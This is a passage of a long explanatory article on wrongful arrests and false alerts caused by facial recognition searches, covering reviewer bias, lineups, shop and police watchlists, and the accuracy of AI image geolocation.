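Distance from the crime should have protected several of these people, but once a warrant existed it worked against them, because the arresting officers belonged to a different force from the one that held the evidence. When Dillon protested, the deputy at his door replied, "This isn't our investigation, it's all Jacksonville." US marshals arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee in July 2025 on a warrant that police in Fargo, North Dakota, had obtained, according to the ACLU of Georgia. Police in Georgia arrested Randal Quran Reid in 2022 on a warrant from Louisiana,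 a state he had never visited. An officer carrying out another force's warrant has little reason to re-examine the evidence, and the detective who could do so may be several states away.

### Why nobody knows the true total

Dillon's lawyers counted 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States by June 2026. Their filing describes that many cases if Dillon's own is included, but the earliest is doubtful. In 2015 the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office arrested Willie Allen Lynch over a $50 cocaine deal after a face search. Lynch maintained that the software had picked the wrong man, but he never obtained the records he needed to test the claim. The ACLU of Georgia lists a 2023 arrest in Reno, Nevada, that Dillon's lawyers don't mention. Leaving out Lynch and adding Reno gives 15, including both gives 16, and the case of "Nick" adds one more to either total.

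The total also depends on whether a list includes arrests that began with a face search by a shop or casino rather than the police, and cases in which the search was only one of several leads.

The date of the count matters at least as much, because cases take a long time to become public. The *First Amended Complaint* lists the months of arrest and first public report for twelve cases.

| Where police sought the arrest | Arrest | First public report | Delay in months |
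|---|---|---|---|
| Woodbridge, New Jersey | February 2019 | December 2020 | 22 |
| Detroit | July 2019 | July 2020 | 12 |
| Detroit (Robert Williams) | January 2020 | June 2020 | 5 |
| Maryland | June 2021 | April 2026 | 58 |
| St. Louis | August 2021 | January 2025 | 41 |
| Maryland (transit police) | March 2022 | February 2023 | 11 |
| Louisiana | November 2022 | January 2023 | 2 |
| Detroit | February 2023 | August 2023 | 6 |
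| Phoenix | October 2024 | January 2026 | 15 |
| New York | April 2025 | August 2025 | 4 |
| Fargo, North Dakota (Angela Lipps) | July 2025 | March 2026 | 8 |
| Orlando | August 2025 | February 2026 | 6 |

The median delay is between nine and ten months. All twelve arrests had happened by the end of 2025, but only eight were public by then. The other four became public over the next four months, so most wrongful arrests made in the second half of 2026 are probably not public yet.

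Some arrests caused by false face matches may never be identified as such. Defendants can challenge a face search only if they know it took place. Dillon's warrant mentioned the search, but if the investigator had written only that a witness picked Dillon from six photographs, the case would have looked like an ordinary mistaken identification and would be missing from every list of these arrests. According to Dillon's lawyers, the Jacksonville Beach rule doesn't cover what officers must tell a judge about a search. Expunging an innocent person's arrest helps that person, but it also removes the record a researcher would look for.

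The known cases are probably also unrepresentative. Many involve people who could show they were somewhere else, often in another state. Someone who lived a mile from the crime and spent the evening alone would have no time sheets to prove where they were. If that person pleaded guilty to a lesser charge to get out of jail, nobody would count the case as a false match.

Publicity also varies by place. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office was involved in the cases of Dillon, Richardson and "Nick". McConvey (2026) argues in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* that the trouble arises when police treat search results, which are only leads, as probable cause. That fits the evidence, but Jacksonville also has reporters who went looking for such cases. A city without such reporters could have just as many wrongful arrests without any of them appearing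 on the list.

Freed-Wessler, one of the lawyers who sued on behalf of Robert Williams, told Action News Jax that almost all the people known to have been wrongly arrested were Black. Dillon's case is an exception, since the police were looking for a white man. Higher false match rates for Black people, which laboratory tests have found in some algorithms, would contribute to this pattern, but so would searching for Black suspects more often. A list of about 15 cases isn't enough to tell the two causes apart.

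None of these counts can be turned into an error rate. FACES alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month, or about 96,000 a year, so it is tempting to divide a handful of arrests by a very large number and conclude that the technology almost never fails. An invented example shows what is wrong with this. Suppose that 100,000 searches lead to 2,000 arrests, of which 20 are of the wrong person. The rate of wrongful arrest is then

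per search: 20 ÷ 100,000 = 0.02%

per arrest: 20 ÷ 2,000 = 1%.

The second figure is 50 times the first, and it is the one that matters to a judge considering a warrant. If only two of the 20 cases became public, both rates would appear to be a tenth of their true size. To calculate either rate, researchers would need to know how many arrests followed face searches and how many of those were mistaken, and a list of publicised cases contains neither number. The list is also weak evidence of how accurate the software is, because an algorithm may return a stranger in most searches and cause no wrongful arrests if detectives rule the strangers out.

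### The police case for face searches

Police argue that a search normally supplies a lead, which detectives then test, and that the result is a solved crime or a cleared suspect. A search can also help an innocent person if it identifies the real culprit after a witness has named somebody else. And about 15 known wrongful arrests over several years is few compared with the number of searches, even allowing for unknown cases.

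This argument has some merit, but the number of searches is a poor measure of the benefit. Many searches produce no useful leads, and police would have solved some of the remaining crimes anyway. A fair estimate would count the suspects a search cleared and the convictions that held up and that police could not have obtained without a search. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office statement about a large toolbox includes neither figure.

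The argument is also weaker because, in the cases that can be followed in detail, police did not have to accept wrongful arrests in order to solve crimes. Calling Richardson's employer or comparing Dillon's address with the manager's description would not have made the police lose any correct matches. Such checks also help solve crimes, because a wrongful arrest diverts police from the real offender.

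## Why human checks miss false matches

Agencies usually answer criticism of face searches by saying that a person reviews every match. The Home Office says this about searches in the UK, and SWGDE, a US working group on digital evidence, says trained staff must review all results. Many reviewers lack that training. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, cite a finding that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face search had completed formal training. Even people who review matches every day often fail to notice when a match is only a lookalike.

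### Choosing among lookalikes

People recognise friends easily but are much worse at matching photographs of strangers. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, put the error rate at up to 20%, even for high-quality photographs with similar poses and uniform lighting. A face search makes the task harder because it selects people who look like the probe image, so the innocent people it returns are the ones a reviewer is most likely to confuse with the culprit.

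*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested reviewers on real passport photographs. An early version of the Cognitec software that UK police later used searched more than a million Australian passport photographs for the eight faces most like each applicant's. In half the trials, the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to find the applicant or say that the list didn't include them.

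Untrained people answered correctly on 47.6% of the lists. Passport officers who checked such lists as part of their job scored 48.1%, and longer-serving officers did no better than the rest. Seven specialist examiners scored 69.1%, but still got about three lists in ten wrong.

Ageing can't explain the errors on lists that left the applicant out, which were about as common as those on lists that included the applicant. It may explain some of the latter, because the older photographs dated from several years earlier. White and colleagues conclude that the software had found strangers who were easier to mistake for the applicant than the faces people had chosen for earlier experiments. In one such experiment, participants made mistakes on only 30% of ten-face arrays.

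The large improvements in software since 2015 haven't necessarily made the reviewer's job easier. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Clothier and colleagues in which newer algorithms listed strangers who were more convincing matches. Examiners then made more mistakes, whether or not the right person was on the list. Longer lists also led reviewers to pick more wrong people and find fewer right ones. In Robert Williams's case, the software ranked him ninth on a list of 243 faces, so it was the human examiner who singled him out.

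A stricter threshold removes many false matches, but people find the remaining ones harder to catch. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) tested 801 untrained people on mistakes by four commercial algorithms. Each participant judged 12 pairs of good photographs. Nine pairs showed two different people whom an algorithm had matched, at thresholds from loose to strict. Participants caught fewer of the false matches that had passed stricter thresholds, and their success also depended on which algorithm had made the mistake. The study used the highest-scoring pairs at each threshold, so typical false matches should be somewhat easier to catch.

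This means that a stricter threshold reduces the final number of mistakes by less than it reduces the number of false matches sent to reviewers. Suppose a loose setting produces 100 false matches and reviewers catch 80% of them, which leaves 20. A setting ten times as strict produces 10, but if reviewers catch only half of those, 5 get through. The stricter setting is still better, but it cuts the final number of mistakes by a factor of four instead of ten.

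### How a stated match sways the reviewer

Participants in those two experiments didn't know the software's score for each face. Police reviewers often do, and some also see the person's criminal record.

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020), 376 volunteers judged whether pairs of similar faces showed the same person. Some volunteers saw only the faces. Others also saw a verdict of "same person" or "different people", attributed to either a computer or a human. Each pair appeared with each verdict equally often, so the verdicts carried no useful information.

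Volunteers mistook two different people for one 19% of the time when they were given no verdict, 25% when the verdict was "same", and 17% when it was "different". It made no difference whether the verdict supposedly came from a computer or a person, although more volunteers had said they distrusted identifications made by other people than those made by a computer.

The researchers also worked out what kind of mistake the verdicts caused. Let H be the share of same-person pairs that volunteers called the same, and F the share of different-person pairs that they called the same. A function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve, with 50% at zero. Then

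sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

Volunteers could tell pairs of photos of the same person from pairs of different people about as well after a "same" verdict as after a "different" one. Their sensitivity, which measures this ability, was 1.24 after "same" and 1.38 after "different", a gap that could be due to chance. But they needed less resemblance to declare a match after a "same" verdict. Their criterion, which measures how alike two faces must look before people call them the same, was 0.05 after "same" and 0.27 after "different".

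An increase from 19% to 25% is modest, and the difficulty of the task causes more errors than the software's verdict does. But the effect may be larger in police work. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that an algorithm's verdict swayed people more when masks hid part of the face, and faces in security footage are often partly hidden too. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that people also rely more on the software when they are in a hurry. Telling reviewers to disregard the software may not help much, since Fysh and Bindemann's participants followed its verdicts even when told to ignore them.

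Evidence about numerical scores is more mixed. Stewart and Kukucka showed 149 members of the public a robbery suspect and three presumably innocent candidates, with scores of 98, 90 and 84 assigned at random. Participants rated the candidate with the 98 as looking most like the suspect. But when they had to say which candidate was the robber, they chose each of the three almost equally often, regardless of score, and 74% picked one of the innocent candidates.

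A second task replaced the scores with random biographical details. Among participants who picked someone, 51% chose the man with supposed convictions for similar crimes, compared with 23% for the man with military service. Criminal history affected whom participants chose, whereas the score had affected only how similar they thought the faces looked. The two tasks aren't directly comparable, because the first used faces of white men and the second used faces of Black men, and most participants were white.

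Natural skill at recognising faces may not protect reviewers from this bias. Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, showed 195 people short corridor videos, sometimes with a statement that the person in the video did or did not match a target face. A statement that the two matched made people faster, more confident and more accurate when it was true. People with better face memory were no less susceptible to the statements. However, only one participant scored high enough to count as a "super-recogniser", someone exceptionally good at recognising faces, so the study provides little evidence about that group.

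### Why a lineup can repeat the mistake

After a reviewer chooses a candidate, police often show the candidate's photograph to a witness. A typical US photo lineup has six pictures, one of the suspect and five of "fillers", people the police know to be innocent.

As in Dillon's case, the suspect is in the lineup because software found a resemblance to the culprit, so the witness's choice isn't independent of the search. The software may have searched millions of photographs to find that face, while an officer picks the five fillers from a much smaller collection. In the Williams case, a detective used "photos that we had saved", according to the ACLU's *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), which supports Porcha Woodruff, a Detroit woman arrested after a false match. If the culprit isn't in the lineup, a witness who compares the six faces with their memory will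 probably find that the lookalike fits best.

Argueta and colleagues tested whether searching more faces makes this worse. Participants first learned a man's face from photographs and then looked for him in six-picture lineups. In some lineups, the researchers replaced him with the closest lookalike from a gallery of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 mugshots and kept the other five pictures the same. Participants wrongly identified lookalikes from larger galleries more often and with more confidence. A witness's confidence is therefore a poor safeguard against these errors, because it can rise with the resemblance that caused them.

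The fillers in this experiment were fairly good, ranking 21st to 25th in similarity among the faces still eligible in the 5,000-image gallery. A detective choosing by eye might choose worse ones. Police galleries are also far larger than 24,000 images. But the experiment used only a few target faces, all of Black men, so we can't tell from it how quickly the risk grows in a gallery of millions.

A lineup is fairer when the fillers resemble the suspect more closely. *A validation of the two-high threshold eyewitness identification model* describes an experiment by Wetmore and colleagues in which 1,584 participants picked the suspect more often when the fillers looked less like him. Police could reduce this bias by taking fillers from similar searches, provided they know those people are innocent. But even in a perfectly fair six-person lineup, an innocent suspect would receive one in six of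 the wrong choices.

A false fingerprint match doesn't create the same problem as a false face match, because people with similar fingerprints don't necessarily look alike. *When Facial Recognition Technology (FRT) Goes Wrong* (Fitzgerald, 2026) gives the example of Brandon Mayfield, whom investigators wrongly linked to the Madrid train bombing through a fingerprint. If a witness picks a fingerprint suspect out of a fair lineup, the choice adds new information.

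An example shows how much this matters. Suppose that police investigate 100 suspects, half of them guilty, and that witnesses pick 60% of the guilty ones. Suppose also that when the culprit is absent, half of witnesses pick somebody. If fingerprints led police to the suspects and the lineups are fair, each innocent suspect has a one-in-six share of those wrong picks, or about an 8% chance of being chosen. Witnesses then pick 30 guilty suspects and about 4 innocent ones, so

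30 ÷ (30 + 4.2) ≈ 88%

of those picked are guilty. Now suppose that a face search supplied the suspects, and that their resemblance to the culprit draws four in five of the wrong picks. Each innocent suspect now has a 40% chance of being chosen, which makes 20 of them, and

30 ÷ (30 + 20) = 60%

of those picked are guilty. The lineup has raised the probability of guilt only from 50% to 60%, although an officer would see the same positive identification in both cases.

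Sometimes the person viewing the lineup isn't a witness. The security guard who picked Williams's photograph had not seen the theft, so the choice was just another comparison of faces.

Detroit's police chief has acknowledged that going straight from a face recognition search to a lineup can "taint the photo lineup", according to the ACLU's *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests*. Under the city's policy, officers were already supposed to investigate further, but an officer could believe a lineup was enough, as with the Jacksonville Beach rule.

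### Reviews that catch more mistakes

Expert reviewers make a large difference. *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) tested 184 people on 20 difficult pairs of photographs. All except the students had three months for the test and could use any tools they had. The score is the chance that a person rates a random same-person pair as more alike than a random different-person pair, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The study also averaged the ratings of several people who had worked separately.

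| Group | People | Median score alone | Median score after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic face examiners | 57 | 0.93 | 1.00 (four people) |
| Face reviewers | 30 | 0.87 | 0.98 (ten people) |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 | 1.00 (three people) |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 | 0.97 (ten people) |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 | 0.88 (ten people) |

The fingerprint examiners had as much time as the face examiners, so time alone doesn't explain the experts' lead. Face examiners made the most dangerous kind of error, strong confidence that two different people were the same, in only 0.9% of comparisons of different people. But a perfect median on 20 pairs doesn't mean that four examiners never err, and the photographs were much better than most security footage.

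Working as a face specialist doesn't guarantee skill, since every group of specialists included somebody who scored below the typical student. Brief training isn't a reliable fix either. Curley and colleagues cite an analysis of 12 studies that found no overall improvement from training. Evidence on whether practice helps is mixed. Fitzgerald reports a study by Heyer and colleagues in which professionals who did more than 50 comparisons a day had a 10% error rate, against 24% for those who did ten or fewer. Yet the passport officers who did no better than untrained people checked about 60 lists a day. The lower error rate in the Heyer study may reflect agencies giving more work to people who are already good at it.

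It is therefore safer to test staff before assigning them this work, as White and colleagues recommend. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) reports that seven super-recognisers scored 76% on White and colleagues' candidate-list test, compared with 46% for students.

Several reviewers are better than one only if they work independently. The gains from averaging came from combining the answers of people who did not know each other's answers. A second reviewer who knows a colleague has declared a match is in much the same position as the volunteers in Howard and colleagues' study, who followed a human's verdict as readily as a computer's.

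Combining one examiner's rating with the best algorithm's score also gave a median of 1.00 in the Phillips experiment, better than two examiners together. That gain may not carry over to police searches. The algorithm in the experiment scored pairs it had not selected, whereas a face reaches the top of a candidate list because the search algorithm gave it a high score. Averaging that score with an examiner's rating would count the same resemblance twice. A different algorithm might add more, but the same lookalike can score highly on both.

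Hiding the software's verdict is a simple way to reduce errors. In the Howard experiment, removing a wrong "same" verdict would have lowered the error rate from 25% to 19%. Stewart and Kukucka suggest hiding scores and shuffling the candidates until the reviewer has recorded a decision, then documenting any change of mind. They also suggest keeping criminal histories hidden and adding lookalikes who could not have committed the crime, such as people who had already died. A reviewer who picks one of these lookalikes has certainly made a mistake, so an agency could measure error rates during real work.

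None of these procedures can rule out an innocent person who looks almost exactly like the culprit, but evidence unrelated to appearance can. In the face-search example, the witnesses picked 30 guilty suspects and 20 innocent ones. Suppose police then check work records or phone data, and this clears 90% of the innocent suspects and none of the guilty. Only 2 innocent suspects remain, and the share who are guilty rises from 60% to 94%.

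The order of these steps matters too. Detroit now requires a supervisor to confirm independent, reliable evidence against a suspect before a photo lineup, and a face search alone doesn't count. Under that rule, police would check the work records first, and witnesses would never see most of the innocent lookalikes.

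## False alerts in shops, casinos and streets

A shop guard has a few minutes at most to check a watchlist alert, because the customer is already in the shop, whereas detectives usually have time to check other evidence before they act on a match.

A detective starts with a crime and a picture of the person who probably committed it, while a watchlist system compares every face that passes the camera with the faces on its list. Nearly all the people it scans aren't on the list. Often there is no new crime, so a wrongly flagged customer can't clear their name by proving they were somewhere else at the time.

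The time to check a match may soon get even shorter. Facewatch, which supplies face recognition to many British shops, plans to alert police about four seconds after a flagged shopper walks in, according to *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged* (Stan, 2026).

### Two error rates for one camera

Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 people walk past a camera and 10 of them are on the list. The system recognises 90% of listed people and raises a false alert for one in every 10,000 others. The expected numbers are

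true alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9

false alerts: 99,990 × 1/10,000 ≈ 10.

The operator can truthfully advertise a false alert rate of 0.01% by dividing the 10 false alerts by the number of people scanned. But 10 of the 19 alerts, or 53%, point to the wrong person. A guard needs the second figure, because a guard sees only the people who set off an alert.

That figure depends heavily on how many people in the crowd are on the list. If 100 were, 10% of alerts would be wrong, compared with 92% if there were just one.

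A longer list can also make alerts less reliable, just as a larger gallery does in a police search. If the operator made the list ten times as long by adding people from distant cities, false alerts could rise to about 100. True alerts would stay at about 9, because hardly any of the new people would visit.

Real deployments show the same gap between the two rates. In early 2020, London's Metropolitan Police scanned 8,600 faces at Oxford Circus and got eight alerts, only one of them correct, according to *London's Metropolitan Police scanned 8,600 people's faces without their consent last week*. In a New Zealand trial in 25 Foodstuffs North Island supermarkets, staff confirmed 1,208 of 1,742 alerts, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025). *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), by the civil liberties group Big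 Brother Watch, gives interim figures for a British Transport Police trial. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* gives a more recent false alert rate for the Metropolitan Police.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Rate per face | Share of alerts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Circus, 2020 | 8,600 | 7 | 1 in 1,200 | 88% |
| Foodstuffs, 2024 | 226 million | up to 534 | 1 in 423,000 | up to 31% |
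| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | 1 in 300,000 | about 1% at most |
| London rail stations, to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | 1 in 330,000 | 100% |

The Foodstuffs row counts as false every alert that staff didn't confirm, though some may have been correct. The Metropolitan Police's 1% is also an upper limit. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests in that period. If each arrest followed a correct alert, there were at least 962 correct alerts for the 10 false ones.

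The two London police forces had almost the same error rate per face. Nearly all of the Metropolitan Police's alerts were right, but the other force's only alert, at the stations, was wrong. Either nobody on the list walked through the stations, or the cameras missed those who did.

### Rite Aid's watchlist

A single bad picture on a watchlist can set off hundreds of false alerts. The US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had many bad pictures on its list (FTC, 2023). According to the complaint, Rite Aid trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible" and enrolled at least tens of thousands of people. It often used blurry camera stills, and sometimes phone snapshots or photographs of a video screen. The company had rules about lighting and pose but regularly broke them.

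In May 2020 staff in the Bronx added a picture to the list, and by July it had set off more than 1,000 alerts. Over 99% of them came from shops in or near Los Angeles. Staff recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of these alerts, each time a "Bad Match", but the picture stayed on the list. Another entry produced over 900 alerts in five days, across more than 130 shops.

Some of the FTC's evidence is indirect. The agency counted over 5,000 alerts in shops more than 100 miles from the one that had added the picture, but some of these could be correct, since shoplifters can travel. It also counted more than 2,000 alerts that placed the same person in distant locations within an implausibly short time. These are stronger evidence because when two alerts conflict like this, at least one is almost certainly wrong.

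Rite Aid chose the threshold with its vendors, but the alerts generally didn't show staff the score. Because the alerts already presented the faces as a match, leaving out the score only kept staff from seeing how weak some matches were. Hiding scores can help when a trained reviewer is comparing two faces afresh. Low scores were more common in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group. In one case, staff called the police about a Black woman after the system matched her to a picture of someone they described as "a white lady with blonde hair".

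Most entries on Rite Aid's list carried an instruction to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused. Company policy was to call out the listed name first, but by July 2020 most entries had no name. Staff recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts, so Rite Aid couldn't work out what share were wrong.

Rite Aid settled and agreed not to use face recognition for five years, according to Inside Privacy. It told ABC7 that it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations (*Rite Aid banned from use of facial recognition in stores*). The allegations were never tested at trial.

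### The Foodstuffs trial

Foodstuffs' facial recognition trial in New Zealand avoided several of these problems. Each supermarket kept its own list, limited to people with a history of seriously harmful behaviour, and two trained staff had to verify each alert before anyone acted. Law firm MinterEllison's *Privacy Commissioner releases findings on facial recognition technology trial* (2025) reports that the trial complied with the country's Privacy Act only because of such protections.

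The staff checks seem to have stopped most false alerts from reaching customers. The company's evaluator found nine cases in which staff approached the wrong person, including two in which they asked the person to leave. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* (2024) says the company got it "right over 98% of the time". That figure fits the approaches staff made after checking, since nine mistakes in roughly 870 approaches is about 1%. It can't describe the alerts themselves, because staff confirmed only 69% of them.

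The company's figure of nine may be too low. Sagen, in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, notes that the full inquiry report estimated up to 13 failures and described another 104 cases with unclear records. Sagen counts all 117 as potential failures, though most are unclear records rather than known mistakes. Without clear records, nobody can confirm the company's figure.

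Foodstuffs raised its threshold from 90% to 92.5% during the trial, after false matches harmed two people. According to Sagen, the inquiry named the failure to check for poor watchlist pictures as one of four factors behind a serious misidentification.

### What happens after an alert

In September 2023 security staff at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, stopped Jason Killinger, a truck driver, after the casino's system matched him to a man banned for sleeping on the premises. According to Killinger's federal complaint, posted on the website The Civil Rights Lawyer (2026), security told a police officer that the software had found a "100 percent match". CDLLife's *Trucker wrongly detained through casino’s AI identification software now suing officer* gives the figure as 99.9%. Neither figure would be the probability that Killinger was the banned man.

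Killinger had a valid Nevada driving licence, a debit card, a pay stub and a Peppermill player's card, all of which could have corroborated his name. The complaint says the officer refused to look at his other identification. While Killinger was in handcuffs, the officer suggested the right explanation, "Could legitimately be you have a doppelgänger running around", according to bodycam footage quoted in Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability*. Killinger spent about 12 hours under arrest, according to Futurism.

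He settled with the casino and sued the officer, and a judge has allowed him to add the city to the suit. Biometric Update reports that the officer says he had made as many as hundreds of such arrests under department policy. If so, other people may have spent a night in jail because of a lookalike and never found a lawyer.

In Britain, staff usually just tell misidentified shoppers to leave. Even perfect face matching wouldn't have prevented some of these mistakes. Staff at a Sainsbury's in south London compared Warren Rajah with a picture on a phone, took his shopping and told him to go. The alert was about somebody else, and they had approached the wrong man, according to SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026). Retail Gazette's *Facial recognition* reports that Facewatch told Rajah he wasn't on its database.

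In Byron Long's case, the watchlist seems to have been wrong. Staff at a B&M shop in Cardiff told him he had stolen £75 worth of goods on an earlier visit, but CCTV confirmed that he had paid for his only item, a packet of cat treats. The system may well have recognised Long correctly, but somebody had linked him to a theft he didn't commit.

At another Sainsbury's, in Dulwich, staff refused to serve Matt Arnold over an alleged incident earlier that week. The company suspended the facial recognition cameras while it investigated, according to Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury’s pauses AI facial recognition cameras after shopper wrongly ejected*.

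Facewatch attributes both Rajah's and Long's cases to human error, so they would presumably not count against its claimed accuracy of 99.98%. Retail Gazette's *Shoppers wrongly accused of theft by facial recognition systems* (2026) gives that figure and a total of more than 50,000 alerts. If 0.02% of alerts were wrong, there would have been about 10 mistakes. If the error rate applies to faces scanned, a shop with 5,000 customers a day would average one mistake a day.

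### Live cameras on the street

The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports that over three million faces passed the force's cameras in 2025, with 12 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. That is far better than at Oxford Circus in 2020. The force says it now uses a threshold of at least 0.6, typically 0.64, and that trained officers review every alert.

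Of the 10 false alerts in the year to September 2025, eight involved Black people. The force wrote in its annual report that the sample was very small and the imbalance wasn't statistically significant, according to the BBC. Whether it was significant depends on the demographics of the people scanned. If half were Black and false alerts were equally likely for everyone, eight or more of the ten would involve Black people about 5% of the time. If 30% were Black, the chance would be about 0.2%. The demographics of the watchlist matter too, because people tend to be falsely matched with someone in their own demographic group.

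Counting arrests also misses much of the harm a false alert can do. According to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*, police spoke briefly to six of the ten people and didn't stop the other four. Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, had a worse experience in February 2024, when a camera near London Bridge matched him to a picture of his brother. He declined to give fingerprints, and officers threatened to arrest him. Big Brother Watch says they held him for almost 30 minutes although he showed them several identity documents.

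Thompson and the group's director, Silkie Carlo, took the force to court and lost in April 2026. In *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the High Court held that the force's policy, adopted seven months after the stop, limits officers' discretion enough to be lawful. The court said it wasn't judging the merits of the technology. LBC reported that both claimants want to challenge the ruling.

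The police planned to start using permanent cameras on Oxford Street in December 2026, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026). At the 2025 rate of false alerts, a camera that scanned 250,000 faces a day would average one false alert daily.

### Do the alerts prevent crime?

*Sainsbury's ejects man misidentified as offender* reports a survey by the retail union Usdaw in which 48% of staff said a customer had threatened them and 9% said one had assaulted them. Sainsbury's says its system has meant "fewer frightening moments for colleagues".

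Foodstuffs has better evidence than most operators. Its evaluator, the analytics firm Scarlatti, estimated that the cameras cut serious harm by 16%, preventing about 100 incidents. About half of the reduction came from staff approaching repeat offenders and the rest from deterrence. But Sagen reports that the comparison shops gradually stopped supplying regular data, so the study relied more on changes over time, which can have other causes. The privacy regulator accepted that the trial reduced harmful behaviour but urged "a degree of caution".

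Even if the estimate is right, the benefits and the harms fall on different people. Staff wrongly threw a woman named Solomon out of a Rotorua supermarket, and she had to deny being a thief in front of her son. The NZ Herald reported that she considered nine compromised shoppers for 100 prevented incidents a high rate of harm. An assault can be far worse than a false accusation, so the cameras might still be worth using. But with better checks, shops could have kept the cameras and avoided some of the false accusations.

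The police count arrests, which are easier to verify than prevented crimes but don't show how many suspects officers would have caught anyway. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that a six-month pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon scanned over 470,000 people and led to 173 arrests. The rail trial scanned more than 500,000 faces, cost £320,000 and led directly to no arrests, according to Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026). Success in Croydon is therefore weak evidence that cameras will work elsewhere.

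### What a wrongly flagged person can do

In the UK, a shopper can ask the shop to explain its decision and request a copy of their data under Article 15 of the UK GDPR, the main data protection law. If the shop stalls, the shopper can complain to the Information Commissioner's Office. CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026), a face recognition vendor's guide, also suggests noting the date, the shop and what staff said. New Zealanders can complain to the business and then to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner. Solomon took her case to the Human Rights Review Tribunal, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

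These routes put most of the work on the person who did nothing wrong. Rajah sent Facewatch his passport and a headshot to establish that he wasn't on the list. Sainsbury's offered him a £75 voucher. B&M offered Long £25, which he refused, and Big Brother Watch complained to the regulator for him.

Someone like Long can ask the shop to delete a false entry, but a customer who only looks like a listed person has no such entry and may set off the same alert on the next visit. To prevent this, the operator would have to replace or remove the picture that keeps matching them, or raise the match threshold. Rite Aid allegedly left such pictures in place even after staff had reported more than 100 false matches for one of them.

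## How AI places a photograph, and how it gets the place wrong

Image geolocation can assign a photograph to the wrong place, much as the false matches described so far attach the wrong name to a face. Suspicion then falls on whoever lives at that place, or on whoever published the picture and said it came from somewhere else.

### Three ways to place a photograph

Retrieval is the oldest method. The software searches a database of photographs with known locations for the ones most like the new picture and copies their location. According to Grainge and colleagues, this works well for landmarks but poorly at a global scale, where many places look alike. As in face search, some photograph in the database is always the closest match, so the software can return a location even if the database has no picture of the right street.

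Classification means dividing the map into cells and training a neural network to pick the cell where a photograph was taken. The answer can't be more precise than the cell. If a cell is a square 50 km wide and the software reports its centre, the average error is about 19 km even when it picks the right cell, assuming photographs are spread evenly. Smaller cells would reduce that error, but many would contain too few photographs for the network to learn from.

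Vision-language models learn about places from huge collections of text and images, and they often match specialised systems without being trained for geolocation. A model may choose a country first, then narrow its answer to a region, a city and perhaps a street, sometimes searching the web as it does so. Each step depends on the one before, so if the country is wrong, the later answers will be wrong too. The model can also write out its reasons, which makes an answer easier to believe whether or not the reasons are sound.

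Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) gives an example of how such reasoning goes wrong. The company showed its models a photograph of a pub called the Stag's Head. Claude Mythos 5 correctly placed it in Cape Town. Two weaker models fixed on a more famous pub of the same name in New Zealand. One answered Wellington, and the other settled on Melbourne, Australia.

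### How accurate the models are now

In the same study, Anthropic tested its models on 6,000 photographs from Flickr, without web search or other tools. The best model, Claude Mythos Preview, had a median error of 37 km and placed 23.7% of the photographs within 1 km. For comparison, the top 0.01% of players of GeoGuessr, an online game in which people guess the location of street scenes, have a median error of 151 km. Anthropic concludes that its models are approaching "superhuman capabilities" on outdoor photographs.

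That comparison is rough. The players saw different pictures and could look around and move within each scene, which should have helped them. But they were playing a competitive game, whereas an investigator may spend days on one photograph and doesn't have to guess.

In an independent test in October 2026, reported in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, Postma and Ramalho (2026) gave a range of AI models 52 photographs that had never appeared online and asked for one set of coordinates for each. Several models placed at least 10 of them within 1 km, and the best placed more than half within 25 km. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, but none was close to perfect at finding the exact spot. The models rarely declined to answer, though one tool rejected four photographs as unsuitable and one model rejected one for lack of information.

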